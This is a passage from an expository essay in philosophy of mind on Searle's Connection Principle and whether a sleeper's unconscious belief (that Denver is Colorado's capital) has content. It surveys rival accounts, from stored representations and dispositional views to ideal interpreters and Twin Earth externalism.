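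The "perhaps" matters because a thing can survive a great change in what it can do. A caterpillar is still the same insect after it becomes a butterfly and can fly. Fodor and Lepore need the difference between almost remembering a word and remembering it to be more like the difference between a doubt and a belief. They say they find such questions hard, but they think Searle is the one who needs an answer, because his principle requires that this sort of replacement never happens.

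Searle likes to ask what fact corresponds to a claim about the unconscious, and the water-seekers show how hard it can be to name one. Suppose that a surgeon supplies the missing connection while a water-seeker is on his way to the kitchen, and the water-seeker suddenly feels thirsty. Now he can say that he wants water, or decide to wait until after his meeting. We could say that his old desire has become conscious, or that a new, conscious desire has replaced it. Even a complete record of his neurons and experiences might fit both descriptions.

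Searle replied to Fodor and Lepore in *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (1994). In his book, he had asked about the sleeper what fact about a brain makes it true that it has unconscious beliefs. It is fair to ask a linguist the same question, but the linguist's failure to answer it would not show that an unconscious state can continue to exist once it becomes conscious.

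Searle can't answer Block by relying only on the last step of his argument, which requires an unconscious state only to be able to *cause* the right conscious thought. The More Conscious People's brain state may well meet that requirement by causing their conscious use of the rule.

### Unconscious rules in the sciences of language and vision

Block remarks that cognitive scientists mostly care whether the brain represents unconscious rules, not whether those rules count as *mental*. But Searle's argument is about aspectual shape, so if it works, it shows that there are no such representations either.

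One of his targets is the psychologist Irvin Rock, who thought that perception involves rapid unconscious inferences. In the Ponzo illusion, two parallel lines of equal length lie one above the other, between two longer lines that converge towards the top like railway tracks. The upper of the two equal lines looks longer. On the standard explanation, the viewer unconsciously infers from the converging lines that the upper line is farther away. She then relies on the rule that a fairly small object's size is roughly proportional to its distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye. The two lines take up the same angle, so if the upper one seems a fifth farther away, it should also seem a fifth longer.

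Searle notes that this explanation is controversial, but he objects to any explanation of this form. He compares such explanations to the old idea that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun because it wants to survive. We now know that a hormone called auxin makes the leaves turn, and that plants whose leaves do this are more likely to survive, but nothing in the plant represents survival as a goal. Searle thinks we should explain the illusion the same way. We consciously see the upper line as farther away and larger, and some mechanism we don't yet understand makes us see it like that.

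Both explanations connect apparent size with apparent distance, but they differ about a viewer who sees the drawing as flat and still sees the upper line as longer. Such a viewer seems quite possible. The upper line doesn't consciously look farther away to her, so either distance has nothing to do with her illusion, or her visual system registers a distance that she doesn't see. Experiments might give us reason to prefer the second explanation. Searle would have to say that her brain only behaves as if it had registered a distance.

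His best example of such as-if intelligence is the *vestibulo-ocular reflex*, which keeps our vision steady when we move our heads. Films shot from a moving car jump about much more than the road seems to when we are driving, because our eyes move to compensate for our head movements. If a driver's head turns ten degrees to the right, his eyes turn about ten degrees to the left.

He may seem to be unconsciously following a rule that his eye movements should be equal and opposite to his head movements. The reflex deals with endlessly many combinations of movements, and it can learn. If he puts on spectacles that magnify everything to twice its size, the image shifts twice as far when he turns his head. His eyes then need to turn about twenty degrees for a ten-degree head turn, and with practice the reflex adjusts.

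Searle points out that we know quite a lot about how this works, and that it doesn't seem to involve any rule. Fluid moves in the semicircular canals of the inner ear and makes neurons fire. The signals travel along a nerve to the brainstem and cerebellum, where they follow two pathways, only one of which changes with learning. Other neurons then make the eye muscles contract. Searle concludes that the unconscious rule-following is an illusion. He suspects that many other explanations in cognitive science seem convincing only because we don't yet know the mechanism.

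The example shows that a simple mechanism can produce behaviour that looks as if it follows a rule. But a description of the neurons that mentions no rule doesn't show that no rule is being followed. Searle agrees that people in Britain drive on the left because they follow a rule, and a description of the neurons in a British driver's brain wouldn't mention that rule either. He distinguishes the driver from the reflex by saying that the driver could become conscious of his rule. This distinction relies on the Connection Principle, so it can't also be a reason to accept the principle.

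Searle's most famous target is Noam Chomsky's theory of *universal grammar*. Children learn the language spoken around them without special teaching, although much of what they hear is fragmentary and full of mistakes. They also seem able to learn only certain kinds of language. Chomsky inferred that all children are born with a capacity for language that includes unconscious grammatical principles. Searle accepts that an inborn mechanism limits which languages children can learn, but he denies that it contains unconscious rules. Humans can see blue but not infrared, and nobody explains this by saying that we unconsciously follow the rule "If it is infrared, don't see it."

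The comparison with infrared is weaker than it looks. Infrared light differs physically from blue light, and the cells in our eyes don't respond to it. Grammar often depends on something less obvious. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front and says "Is the man who is tall happy?", not "Is the man who tall is happy?" She can't tell from the sound of the two words which one to move. Her brain has to respond somehow to the fact that "who is tall" belongs to the description of the man.

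This doesn't prove that her brain represents the sentence's structure, though it makes the claim more tempting. Searle suggests that a *connectionist* system, a network of simple units with adjustable links, might turn meaningful input into meaningful output without any rules or inferences in between. If a network could learn to form such questions, we would still have to examine its links to find out whether any pattern in them matched the sentence's structure.

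Searle and Chomsky had argued about this before. In 1976, Searle asked for evidence that the content of a rule helps to cause people's speech, and objected that predicting what they say isn't enough. Chomsky answered in 1986 that if the best theory explains someone's use of language partly by certain rules, this is reason enough to believe the rules help to cause it. Scientists often reason this way about things they can't observe. Searle later objected that Chomsky assumes a theory with such rules makes sense.

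*Accessibility "in principle"* (Chomsky, 1990) is one of the commentaries on Searle's article. By Searle's account, Chomsky treated the article as a continuation of the earlier dispute, and took Searle to believe that we know our own minds with a special "inner eye". Searle replied that the earlier dispute was about evidence for unconscious rules, whereas he was now asking what such a rule could be. He also wrote that our knowledge of our own conscious states is rather imperfect, and that he doesn't believe in introspection as a kind of inner perception.

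Searle is right that these are different questions, but Chomsky's standard of evidence is relevant to both. If the best explanation of how a woman forms questions includes a brain state that tracks where "who is tall" begins and ends, then that state is at least a candidate for the rule. Searle would say that the state is only neurophysiology, but he says the same of the sleeper's belief while the sleeper is asleep, and he still counts it as a belief.

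One compromise distinguishes what someone thinks from the processes that lead her to think it. The philosopher Dan Lloyd suggests that we might have first-person authority over our thoughts but depend on science to learn how we come to have them. Searle similarly allows that if seeing one face reminds a man of another because they look alike, he need not be following any rule about resemblance. The distinction would suit "finger" and "singer" quite well, because a speaker knows which word she is saying and may have no idea why she pronounces it as she does. It is less helpful with the Ponzo illusion. If the viewer's visual system registers one line as farther away when both look flat to her, her brain represents a distance she isn't conscious of.

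## A back pain that lasts through the night, and whether unconscious states are real

Linguists and their critics disagree about whether the brain contains unconscious rules, which looks like a question of fact. Searle thinks some other disputes about the unconscious are only about words, and he uses a bad back as an example.

Suppose chronic back pain keeps a man awake until one o'clock, when he falls into a dreamless sleep. At four the pain wakes him. We can describe his night in two ways. Perhaps the pain stopped when he fell asleep, and a process that would have hurt him if he had been awake woke him at four and began to hurt. Or perhaps he was in pain all night but didn't feel it between one and four.

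Searle finds it at least as natural to say that the man's back pain continued while he slept as to say that it stopped, though many people think that nobody can have a pain he doesn't feel. Searle thinks it would be even more tempting to say that the pain continued if the man moved in his sleep in ways that protected his back. But he doesn't think that one description is true and the other false. On both descriptions, a process in the man's nervous system continued while he slept, and it could cause both conscious pain and the behaviour that goes with it. People who agree about this but argue about whether "the pain" continued disagree only about which words to use.

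Some questions about the night are factual. A disc in the man's spine may have pressed on a nerve all night, or the pressure may have eased at one and returned at four, when he rolled over. If it eased, neither party should say that he was in pain at three. But once they agree about the nerve, his movements and what he would have felt if a noise had woken him, it is hard to think of anything else they could find out.

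They might still disagree about the ache itself, the distinctive quality that makes pain unpleasant. If an ache could exist without anyone feeling it, there would be a further fact about whether it continued until four. Searle assumes there are no unfelt aches.

### Freud's furniture

Searle extends his verdict to the old dispute between Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and opponents who insisted that all mental states are conscious. He thinks the question of whether unconscious mental states exist can only mean whether some nonconscious brain states can cause conscious thoughts and matching behaviour. Neither side had any reason to deny that they can, so he calls the traditional arguments "factually empty".

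This claim about Freud is surprising, because Searle also thinks Freud was wrong about what unconscious states are. On Searle's reading, Freud held that all mental states are unconscious in themselves, and that becoming conscious of one is like perceiving an object. An unconscious state would then already be there before anyone became conscious of it. Freud compared such states to photographic negatives, which have the shapes in them before anyone makes a print.

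Searle first repeats his objection about the sleeper, that neurons have no aspectual shape. He also objects to the comparison with perception. When a woman sees a bicycle, we can distinguish the bicycle from her seeing it, and if she shuts her eyes the bicycle is still there. But if we take the conscious thinking away from her conscious thought that Bush is president, Searle says, nothing is left. He also suspects an infinite regress. If perceiving a mental state is itself a mental state, it must also be unconscious in itself, so she would need to perceive the perceiving too.

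Freud would have answered that the unconscious thought is left when we take away the conscious thinking. Searle needs an argument that it isn't, and the comparison with the bicycle isn't one. Freud can probably stop the regress too. The woman can see a bicycle without noticing that she sees it, so she could likewise perceive her own thought without perceiving that she does. Searle admits he isn't sure about the regress.

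He may also have misread Freud. Crane (2017) points out in *The Unity of Unconsciousness* that Freud was not the first to believe in unconscious mental states. Leibniz wrote in 1704 about perceptions too small or too monotonous to attract our attention. Crane thinks Freud's innovation was to treat the unconscious as a system with its own rules, whose ideas the conscious mind resists. If so, an unconscious wish may be quite unlike a conscious wish without the consciousness, and the furniture is a poor comparison.

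But on either reading, Freud thought that unconscious wishes affect people who are unaware of them. Whether the wishes do this because of what they are wishes *for* doesn't seem to be a question about words.

### The man on the floor

Searle discusses a hypnotist who orders a man in a trance to crawl around on the floor once the trance ends. Afterwards, the man says, "I think I may have lost my watch on this floor somewhere," and starts crawling. Searle accepts that the watch is not the man's real reason and that he is unconsciously obeying the hypnotist.

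If the hypnotist had told him to open a window instead, he would have opened one, and perhaps complained about the heat. So what he does depends on what the order was, although he isn't conscious of any order. The content of the order therefore seems to be somehow in him while he crawls.

Searle's account seems to leave no room for this. He holds that while the man is unaware of his motive, there are only brain states that could cause conscious thoughts about the order and the behaviour of someone who had those thoughts. The philosopher Tárik de Athayde Prata thinks that this is not enough. The argument of Prata (2022), in *A Teoria Disposicional de Searle e o Problema da Causação Mental Inconsciente*, is roughly as follows:

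1. We believe in unconscious mental states because they explain what people do.
2. They can explain it only if they cause it.
3. To cause it, they need their mental features. An intention has to represent something, and a pain has to have its painful quality.
4. These features must exist at the time. The capacity to produce them later is not enough.
5. So the features exist while the person is unconscious of them, and they don't depend on consciousness.

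Prata thinks Searle is closer to Descartes than he admits. Descartes told his critic Antoine Arnauld that we are always aware of what our minds are doing, but only potentially aware of what they have the power to do. Searle similarly treats unconscious states as capacities. Prata objects that Searle also wants these states to influence people while the states are still unconscious.

Searle could reply that capacities do explain things. If a red shirt comes out of the wash with white patches, "there was bleach in the machine" is a good explanation, even though it describes the liquid by what it can do. Similarly, we learn from "he unconsciously intended to crawl" which sort of brain state made the man crawl, and that the watch played no part.

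However, the bleach explains the patches because it whitened them. The state in the man's brain made him crawl without producing a conscious thought about the order. Identifying that state by the thoughts it could have produced seems like explaining why bleach stung someone's eyes by saying that it can whiten shirts. Searle does include behaviour in the capacity, but only behaviour appropriate for someone with certain thoughts, and the content of those thoughts makes crawling appropriate.

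A more complicated order makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose the hypnotist says, "Crawl to the tallest person in the room," and the tallest person is the man's employer. While he is crawling, a taller guest comes in, and he changes direction. He must have been crawling towards his employer as the tallest person present, not as his employer. So the difference between these two aspects affects where he goes, even though he has no conscious thought of either. Something in him must correspond to that difference while he is crawling.

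It doesn't follow that this something has an aspectual shape by itself. When a cashier scans a tin of beans, the stripes on the label make the till charge a certain price, but they stand for beans only because of an entry in the shop's computer. Similarly, a pattern in the man's brain might send him towards the tallest person but be about tallness only because of the conscious thoughts it can cause.

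Searle can therefore resist Prata's third step. The pattern causes the crawling, and the conscious thoughts that the pattern could produce give the pattern its content. But then the content of an unconscious intention would never affect what anyone does. We could still use it to predict where the man will crawl, as we can use the name on the tin to predict the price. Another of Searle's examples is a boy who rebels at school because he unconsciously hates his father. Someone who says this about a boy probably means more than that we can use the content of his hatred to predict his rebellion.

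None of this applies directly to the sleeper, because his belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado isn't making him do anything. A theory could accept that the hypnotised man has an unconscious thought that is affecting what he does, and still hold that the sleeper has only a capacity. We therefore need to ask what is true of the sleeper while his belief is idle.

### A record in his brain

The simplest answer is that his brain contains a record that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and that this record is the belief. Crane calls this sort of answer the usual view, though he opposes it. On this view, each belief is a separate state with its own content, of the same kind that conscious thoughts have. The record might be a sentence in the language of thought.

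The main attraction of this view is that people seem to acquire and lose beliefs one at a time. A boy can learn the capital of Colorado without learning the capital of Utah. Thirty years later he may remember that fact and nothing else from the lesson. This makes sense if his brain stored the fact separately. One record would also explain several things about him, such as his answer in a quiz and his surprise at a map that marks Boulder as the capital.

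Crane objects that if beliefs were separate states, we should in principle be able to count them. Yet it would be absurd to say that the sleeper has exactly 1,758,876 beliefs, whereas he does have an exact number of hairs, even if nobody has counted them. Defenders of the usual view say that the brain records only some core beliefs and derives the rest. Crane replies that nobody has given even a vague criterion for telling core beliefs from derived ones.

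This objection may ask for too much precision. There are hills in Wales, even though nobody can say exactly how many, because it is unclear where one stops and the next begins. A defender can say that the brain records some facts and not others, and that neuroscientists will have to find out which.

Another of Crane's examples is harder to answer. Three people on Westminster Bridge all believe that the building in front of them is the British Parliament. Alice is an expert on the constitution. Bert thinks that "British" means "English". Carol doesn't distinguish Parliament from the government. Each would draw different conclusions from the belief. If the meaning of a record depended on its links to other records, their records would therefore mean different things, yet we say that all three people believe the same thing.

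The defender could separate what the belief represents from the other information people associate with it. He would then need to say what makes a record represent Parliament, or Denver, apart from those associations. It may depend on consciousness after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loar, Horgan and others have suggested that a standing belief gets its content from its functional connections to many conscious states. The sleeper's record might be about Denver because of how it is connected to his experiences of hearing the name and seeing it on maps. This account depends on the claim that those experiences have definite contents themselves. But it allows the record to have its content while he sleeps, without being conscious or merely a capacity for one particular thought.

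### What he is ready to do, feel and think

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000) thinks we can say what it is to believe something without mentioning records. He describes a belief as a cluster of dispositions. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he is disposed to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Joe can lack some of the dispositions we associate with the belief and still have it, as long as he fits the pattern well enough, just as a person can be hot-tempered without losing her temper on every occasion.

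This gives Schwitzgebel an advantage over Searle, who mentions behaviour but defines unconscious beliefs by the conscious thoughts they can produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Christopher Peacocke's objection to views like Searle's. Suppose a man denies that he is sexist and consciously thinks that women are as able as men, but treats his female colleagues as if they were stupid. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, and it would be odd to credit him with a belief in equality just because of his conscious thoughts.

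One might reply that he does believe in equality but fails to live up to it. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* gives this reply some support by arguing that anyone who is disposed to judge something is rationally committed to drawing conclusions from it, and that a state which commits someone in this way is a belief. A man who judges that women are equally able, and who believes that equally able people deserve equal pay, is irrational if he refuses to conclude that women deserve equal pay.

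Schwitzgebel would list what the man is disposed to say, feel and do. He thinks that once we have the whole list, there is no further question about what the man really believes, so he doesn't need to decide which of these descriptions is right. His own example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely defends the boy to her husband, but she is frightened and suspicious when he slouches in at night with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks she is somewhere between believing that he smokes and not believing it.

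Forgetting also produces cases like this. Schwitzgebel was gradually forgetting the phone number of his old apartment. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list. Suppose the sleeper's knowledge of state capitals has faded in the same way, so that if someone woke him he would recognise "Denver" as the capital of Colorado but couldn't recall it himself. It would be misleading to say simply that he has the belief or that he lacks it.

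The ordinary sleeper fits the pattern much better, and departs from it only because he is asleep. If a guest asks Joe for a beer and Joe says nothing, his silence normally counts against his believing that he has any. But it doesn't count if a gunman is threatening him or if he has blacked out. Schwitzgebel says that "a general shutdown of the mind" seems to excuse this kind of silence, and dreamless sleep is presumably such a shutdown.

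The difficulty is that the same excuse applies to the neighbour, who thinks the capital is Boulder and is also asleep. The two men would say, think and feel different things if they woke up, but we can still ask what makes this true of them at three o'clock. Similarly, someone who asks why salt dissolves in water wants to know what it is about salt's structure that makes it soluble.

Schwitzgebel can answer that he wants to know when we can correctly say that someone believes something, not to explain the dispositions. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how the person's brain produces the right pattern of dispositions. He also accepts that theories of stored representations will be more useful in some contexts. The sleeper may well be ready to say "Denver" because of a record in his brain, but someone with a differently organised brain could have the same belief without one.

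It is harder to say how complete and how long a shutdown can be before it stops being an excuse. A man who faints for ten seconds obviously keeps his beliefs, but it is less clear whether a man who will never come out of a coma does. Schwitzgebel considers the idea that a lapse is excusable if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances, but he doubts that this adds much to saying that the dispositions hold when all else is equal. He thinks we have to rely on judgement, which is easy enough for ordinary sleep.

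### Someone to interpret him

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if and only if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about the world except what unconscious states represent. So she knows the state of every neuron in the sleeper's brain and what all his conscious experiences have been like. If she considered him at three in the morning, she would say that he believes Denver is the capital of Colorado.

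The account has the advantage of covering standing beliefs and unconscious processes in the same way. Kriegel can say that the woman who sees the Ponzo drawing as flat has a state in her visual system that represents one line as farther away, even if she could never become conscious of the distance, as long as this is the best interpretation.

One might object that no such interpreter exists, and that a belief can't get its content from a judgement nobody makes. But some properties do seem to depend on hypothetical reactions. A joke can be funny before its author tells it to anyone, perhaps because people would laugh if they heard it. Kriegel could similarly say that the sleeper's belief is about Denver because the interpreter would judge that it is.

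The comparison is less helpful when we ask about the interpreter's reasons. People often laugh without a reason, but a perfectly rational interpreter must have good reasons for choosing Denver rather than Boulder. If those reasons already settle what the sleeper believes, it is unclear why we need the interpreter, and if they don't, he has no belief about Denver apart from her verdict. Kriegel seems prepared to accept something like this, since he has conceded that his account effectively eliminates unconscious content.

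Other philosophers rely on real interpreters. In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, Crane and Farkas describe two friends who disagree about a doctor called Maja. Ali thinks she wants to stay in her country, although she is unhappy with much of her life there. Sofia thinks she wants to leave but is too anxious about uprooting her family. Maja has recently been looking at foreign job offers and telling herself she is just curious.

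Crane and Farkas deny that one of the friends has to be right. Maja has many dispositions, some of which suggest that she wants to leave and some that she doesn't. Crane and Farkas call the unconscious basis of all these dispositions her *Worldview*. When Ali and Sofia say what she wants, each gives a simplified model of her Worldview. Scientists simplify in a similar way when they treat a planet's mass as evenly distributed. The planet is real, but no planet's mass is distributed that way. Crane and Farkas conclude that standing beliefs and desires are less real than conscious episodes, such as Maja's thought when she finally decides that she wants to go.

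Schwitzgebel would probably say that Maja is in between wanting to leave and not wanting to, and that both friends are mistaken. Crane and Farkas think either description can be acceptable, provided the model is plausible. They also avoid a problem for Daniel Dennett, who held that having beliefs is a matter of being open to a certain kind of interpretation. If this were true of all mental states, the interpreter's own judgement would need an interpreter, and so on. Crane and Farkas stop the regress by allowing conscious judgements to have content without anyone interpreting them.

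They consider the objection that Maja's Worldview must include her dispositions to judge what she wants. Her Worldview would then already have settled what she would conclude, so perhaps she wanted to leave all along. They reply that she is free to emphasise some considerations and play down others, so her dispositions alone don't determine the result. Readers who doubt that we have this freedom will not find the reply very convincing. A better reply might be that being disposed to decide that one wants something is not yet wanting it. A man may be disposed to fall for a persuasive salesman and decide that he wants a boat, without having wanted one before they met.

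The sleeper's belief about Denver is much simpler than Maja's desire, and he doesn't have to make up his mind about it. Crane and Farkas say that Maja's belief that she is called "Maja" is a good candidate for one that really exists, and the same should apply to his. They have some doubts even about simple beliefs. A hotel guest who has moved from the first floor to the seventh may still press the button for the first floor, although he knows where his room is. If having a belief required a perfect set of dispositions, he wouldn't believe that his room is on the seventh floor. But they allow that the ordinary notion of belief may be loose enough to permit such slips. If it is, their account gives no reason to deny that the sleeper literally believes that Denver is the capital.

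### No content until morning

Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory have to explain how the sleeper's belief relates to conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the theory, revised in May 2026, lists Searle, Kriegel and David Bourget among those who think standing beliefs derive their content from conscious states. Galen Strawson, Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt deny that standing beliefs have any content. In Strawson's words, "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state."

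Strawson thinks that to have a belief is to be disposed to have certain contentful states, such as the conscious thought that Denver is the capital of Colorado. On this view, the sleeping man still has an opinion about Colorado because he has the disposition, but nothing in him is about Denver while he sleeps. Strawson makes a similar point about a CD, which can be used to produce music although there isn't any music in it.

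This seems the most straightforward conclusion from Searle's own argument. If the sleeper has only a brain that can produce thoughts about Denver, there seems to be no reason to insist that his belief is already about Denver. Strawson can also avoid the objection that a seed is not an unconscious tree, because he doesn't claim that the capacity for a thought is a thought.

But it is hard to describe the sleeper and his neighbour without mentioning content. The two men disagree about the capital of Colorado, and they still disagree after they fall asleep. If neither of them is then in a state that represents anything, it is unclear what they disagree about.

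Strawson could say that the two sleepers disagree only in the sense that they would have conflicting thoughts if they woke up. Two CDs differ in the same way if one would play Mozart and the other Beethoven. We do call one of them a recording of Mozart even when it is in its case, and it hardly matters whether we call this "content". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute about standing beliefs may be partly terminological, because most of those involved agree that the sleeper is disposed to have conscious thoughts and differ about whether to call such dispositions intentional. Searle's verdict on the back pain is much the same.

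The hypnotised man is harder for Strawson to explain. A CD in its case doesn't do anything, but something in the man is making him crawl to the tallest person in the room. Strawson could call it a brain state that has the right effects but no content. He would then have to say that when we explain the man's behaviour by an unconscious intention, we aren't describing anything in him that is about crawling.

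### An ache that nobody feels

The philosopher Sam Coleman agrees with Strawson that the capacity for a contentful thought is not itself a contentful thought, but he thinks that people have unconscious thoughts as well as capacities. A pedestrian's beliefs about the traffic may guide his steps while he consciously thinks about something else. If so, he must have more than a capacity to think about traffic later. Coleman also thinks that people make inferences unconsciously, which requires thoughts whose contents support one another.

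If felt qualities give thoughts their content, as supporters of phenomenal intentionality hold, it seems the pedestrian's unconscious thoughts must have such qualities too, although he isn't conscious of them. Coleman accepts this consequence. In *An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities*, he observes that we ordinarily think the qualities of our experiences affect our behaviour, as when pain makes us recoil or an itch makes us scratch. He believes such qualities can exist both consciously and unconsciously.

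If Coleman is right, unconscious thoughts can be as definite as conscious ones, and they can have their content when they affect what someone does, as Prata requires. He doesn't need to rely on thoughts the person might have later, or on how anyone would interpret that person.

The obvious objection is that an unconscious ache is a contradiction. An ache seems to be just a way of feeling, so if nobody feels anything, there is no ache. Coleman replies that we can distinguish a quality from someone's awareness of it. Many early twentieth-century philosophers thought that in perception we are directly aware of "sense-data", such as coloured patches. On many versions of this theory, sense-data could exist when nobody was aware of them. Qualities also help us tell things apart, as when someone picks out a ripe tomato by its colour, and it isn't obvious that we must be conscious of qualities for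 them to help us in this way.

This reply makes it easier to conceive of unfelt colour qualities than unfelt aches, because we are used to thinking that a tomato stays red in a dark cupboard. It also doesn't show that the sleeper has any unfelt qualities. Coleman argues mainly from thoughts that are guiding someone's behaviour or reasoning, and the Denver belief guides neither at three o'clock. He allows that we sometimes have only a disposition to form a belief, and he regards the number of unconscious beliefs a person has as an empirical question. So he could say that the sleeper has an unconscious thought about Denver all night, or that there is none until something calls for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy knows of no one who claims that standing beliefs in general have phenomenal content of their own.

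If Coleman is right that there can be unfelt aches, then the man with the bad back either had one at three in the morning or didn't, and Searle is wrong that the two descriptions fit exactly the same facts. It would be very difficult to find out which. The man can't tell us, because he felt nothing. If he kept rolling off his sore side, we might suspect that the ache was making him do it, but the signals in his nerves would explain the movement just as well.

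The accounts give the following answers about the man who believes, at three in the morning, that Denver is the capital of Colorado:

| Account | Does he literally believe it? | What fact makes it so? | Where does the content come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's capacity for conscious thought | Yes | His brain can cause the conscious thought that Denver is the capital | The conscious thought |
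| Stored representation | Yes | His brain contains a record of it | Disputed: the record's links to other records or to conscious states, its causes, or its function |
| Dispositions to act, feel and think | Yes, and sleep excuses his silence | Once awake, he would mostly act, feel and think as such a believer does | The pattern of dispositions that people associate with the belief |
| Ideal interpreter | Yes | An ideal interpreter would ascribe the belief to him | The interpreter's conscious judgement |
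| Simplified models | Probably, since the case is so simple | His dispositions closely fit the model | His Worldview represents the world in a general way, and the conscious judgement of whoever ascribes the belief makes the content definite |
| No content without consciousness | Yes, but he is in no state that is about Denver | He is disposed to have the conscious thought | There is none until he has the thought |
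| Unfelt qualities | Yes, if he has an unconscious thought about Denver; otherwise he may only be disposed to form the belief | The unconscious thought is present in him | The qualities of that thought |

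## Otto's notebook, Twin Earth and facts outside the sleeper's head

Searle's fifth step is that nothing exists in the sleeping man except neurophysiology. Even if that is true, there are also facts about his past and surroundings. He grew up on a planet with a city called Denver, a teacher once told him about it, and there is an atlas downstairs. A belief might have its content partly because of where it came from, just as the copy of the El Greco was a forgery because of who painted it.

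This view is called *externalism about content*. If it is true, Searle was wrong to look only at the man's brain, and so were the critics who expected to find the whole answer there.

### Two sleepers on two planets

The best-known argument for externalism is a story that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O. It looks and tastes the same, and the people there call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ.

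Suppose that a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are both in dreamless sleep in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemical formula of what they call "water". Their brains match, except that one contains H2O and the other contains XYZ, the liquid called "water" on Twin Earth. That difference presumably doesn't determine what their thoughts are about. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam allows us to suppose that two such doubles are alike even in their feelings and interior monologue. He still thinks that the word "water" applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, although scientists would have needed about fifty more years to discover the difference.

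We can show that the two men believe different things by asking whether their beliefs are true. Suppose a traveller has left a bottle of XYZ beside each bed, and each man fell asleep believing what he would express as "There is water in the bottle." The man on Twin Earth is right, but the man on Earth is wrong, because his bottle contains a liquid that only looks like water. Their brains match and so do their bottles, so one belief can be true and the other false only if the beliefs have different contents.

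Lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that the argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. Someone might reply that there are two kinds of water, and that both men are right about their bottles. But Putnam's intuition fits how we talk about other substances. A man who learns that his nugget is iron pyrites says that it was never gold, not that it was another kind of gold.

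The sleeper's belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado illustrates the same point without chemistry. Suppose Twin Earth also has a city called Denver, and the twin learned about that one at school. If our Colorado moved its capital to Pueblo during the night, the man on Earth would have a false belief and his twin would still have a true one, so it would be very odd to say that they had believed the same thing.

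What a person believes can also depend on how other people use words. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief, because doctors use "arthritis" only for diseases of the joints. If doctors had used the word more widely, a man with the same brain and the same ache would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

If these arguments work, a complete description of the sleeping brain leaves out something the belief's content depends on. Searle can't supply it by adding that the brain can cause conscious thoughts, because when the twins wake up, each will have a thought about "Denver" that feels just like the other's. Searle could say that these thoughts differ in content even though they feel alike, but then something besides the feeling must make them differ.

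### Searle keeps meaning in the head

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle describes his approach as partly in the spirit of the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a word refers to an object because the object fits the word's sense. Searle agrees with Putnam that the sense of "water" can't be a list of properties such as "clear, colourless, tasteless liquid", since XYZ would fit it too. In remarks reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Searle on externalism* (2012), he suggests that water is whatever is the same liquid as the cause of *this visual experience*.

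This definition is *indexical*, which means what it picks out depends on who is using it and when. Two men who say "I am hungry" follow the same rule for the word "I", but each is talking about himself. Similarly, the twins can have matching definitions in their heads that pick out different liquids, because each definition refers to its owner's experience. Wenzel's *Where After All Are the Meanings?* lists this self-reference among the ideas that Searle uses against Putnam.

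Searle has shown that the twins' heads may contain more than Putnam thought. But the cause of a man's experience depends partly on the river he was looking at. If the river had contained XYZ, he could have had the same brain and the same definition, but his beliefs would have been about XYZ.

Searle might accept this and say that he is interested in aspectual shape, the way a belief presents what it is about, and that the twins' beliefs may well share it. This is a good reply in the case of water. Twin Earth shows that what a belief is about depends on things outside the brain, but it doesn't settle whether aspectual shape does too.

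His definition is harder to apply to a sleeper, though, because a man in dreamless sleep has no visual experience for "this" to refer to. We can't use his first experience on waking, because someone might carry him to Twin Earth during the night. The first liquid he saw in the morning would then be XYZ, but his beliefs at three o'clock would surely have been about the liquid he grew up with. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) makes the same judgement about a person who has just teleported there, and gives her history as the reason. So the definition has to refer to an experience from the man's past, and what caused that experience is not a fact about his brain tonight.

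In his London Review of Books review of Searle's book, Richard Rorty quotes Searle's basic assumption that causal relations matter to intentionality only so far as they affect the brain. Searle writes that some form of internalism must be right "because there isn't anything else to do the ..." But the rivers affected both twins' brains in the same way, so those effects can't determine which river either man has beliefs about.

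### A frog, a fly and a pellet

Several philosophers have tried to describe something other than consciousness that could fix what a mind represents. Many of them test their theories on a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. In a pond this gets it flies, but it will also snap at pellets that an experimenter flicks past. Let R be the state of the frog's brain that sets off the tongue. R might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing, and whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet depends on which of these R represents.

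On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since pellets also cause the frog's state R, R would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would have made no mistake. It could never make one, because anything that caused R would be part of what R means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the *disjunction problem*, and no solution is generally accepted.

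Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that a fly is present if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability of a fly is exactly one. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it. If people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels set them off, ringing would no longer carry that information. Information of this kind can't be false, but representations can, so Dretske added that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, whether or not it succeeds.

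In 1981, Dretske thought a state could acquire its function during a period of learning, after which mistakes were possible. Jerry Fodor objected that if a child mistakes a fox for a dog the day after she finishes learning "dog", she would have done the same had she seen the fox the day before, so she may have learned "dog or fox". The frog avoids this problem if its snapping is innate and its ancestors never met a pellet. In that case, natural selection recruited the state R in ponds where it indicated flies, so the pellet causes a mistake.

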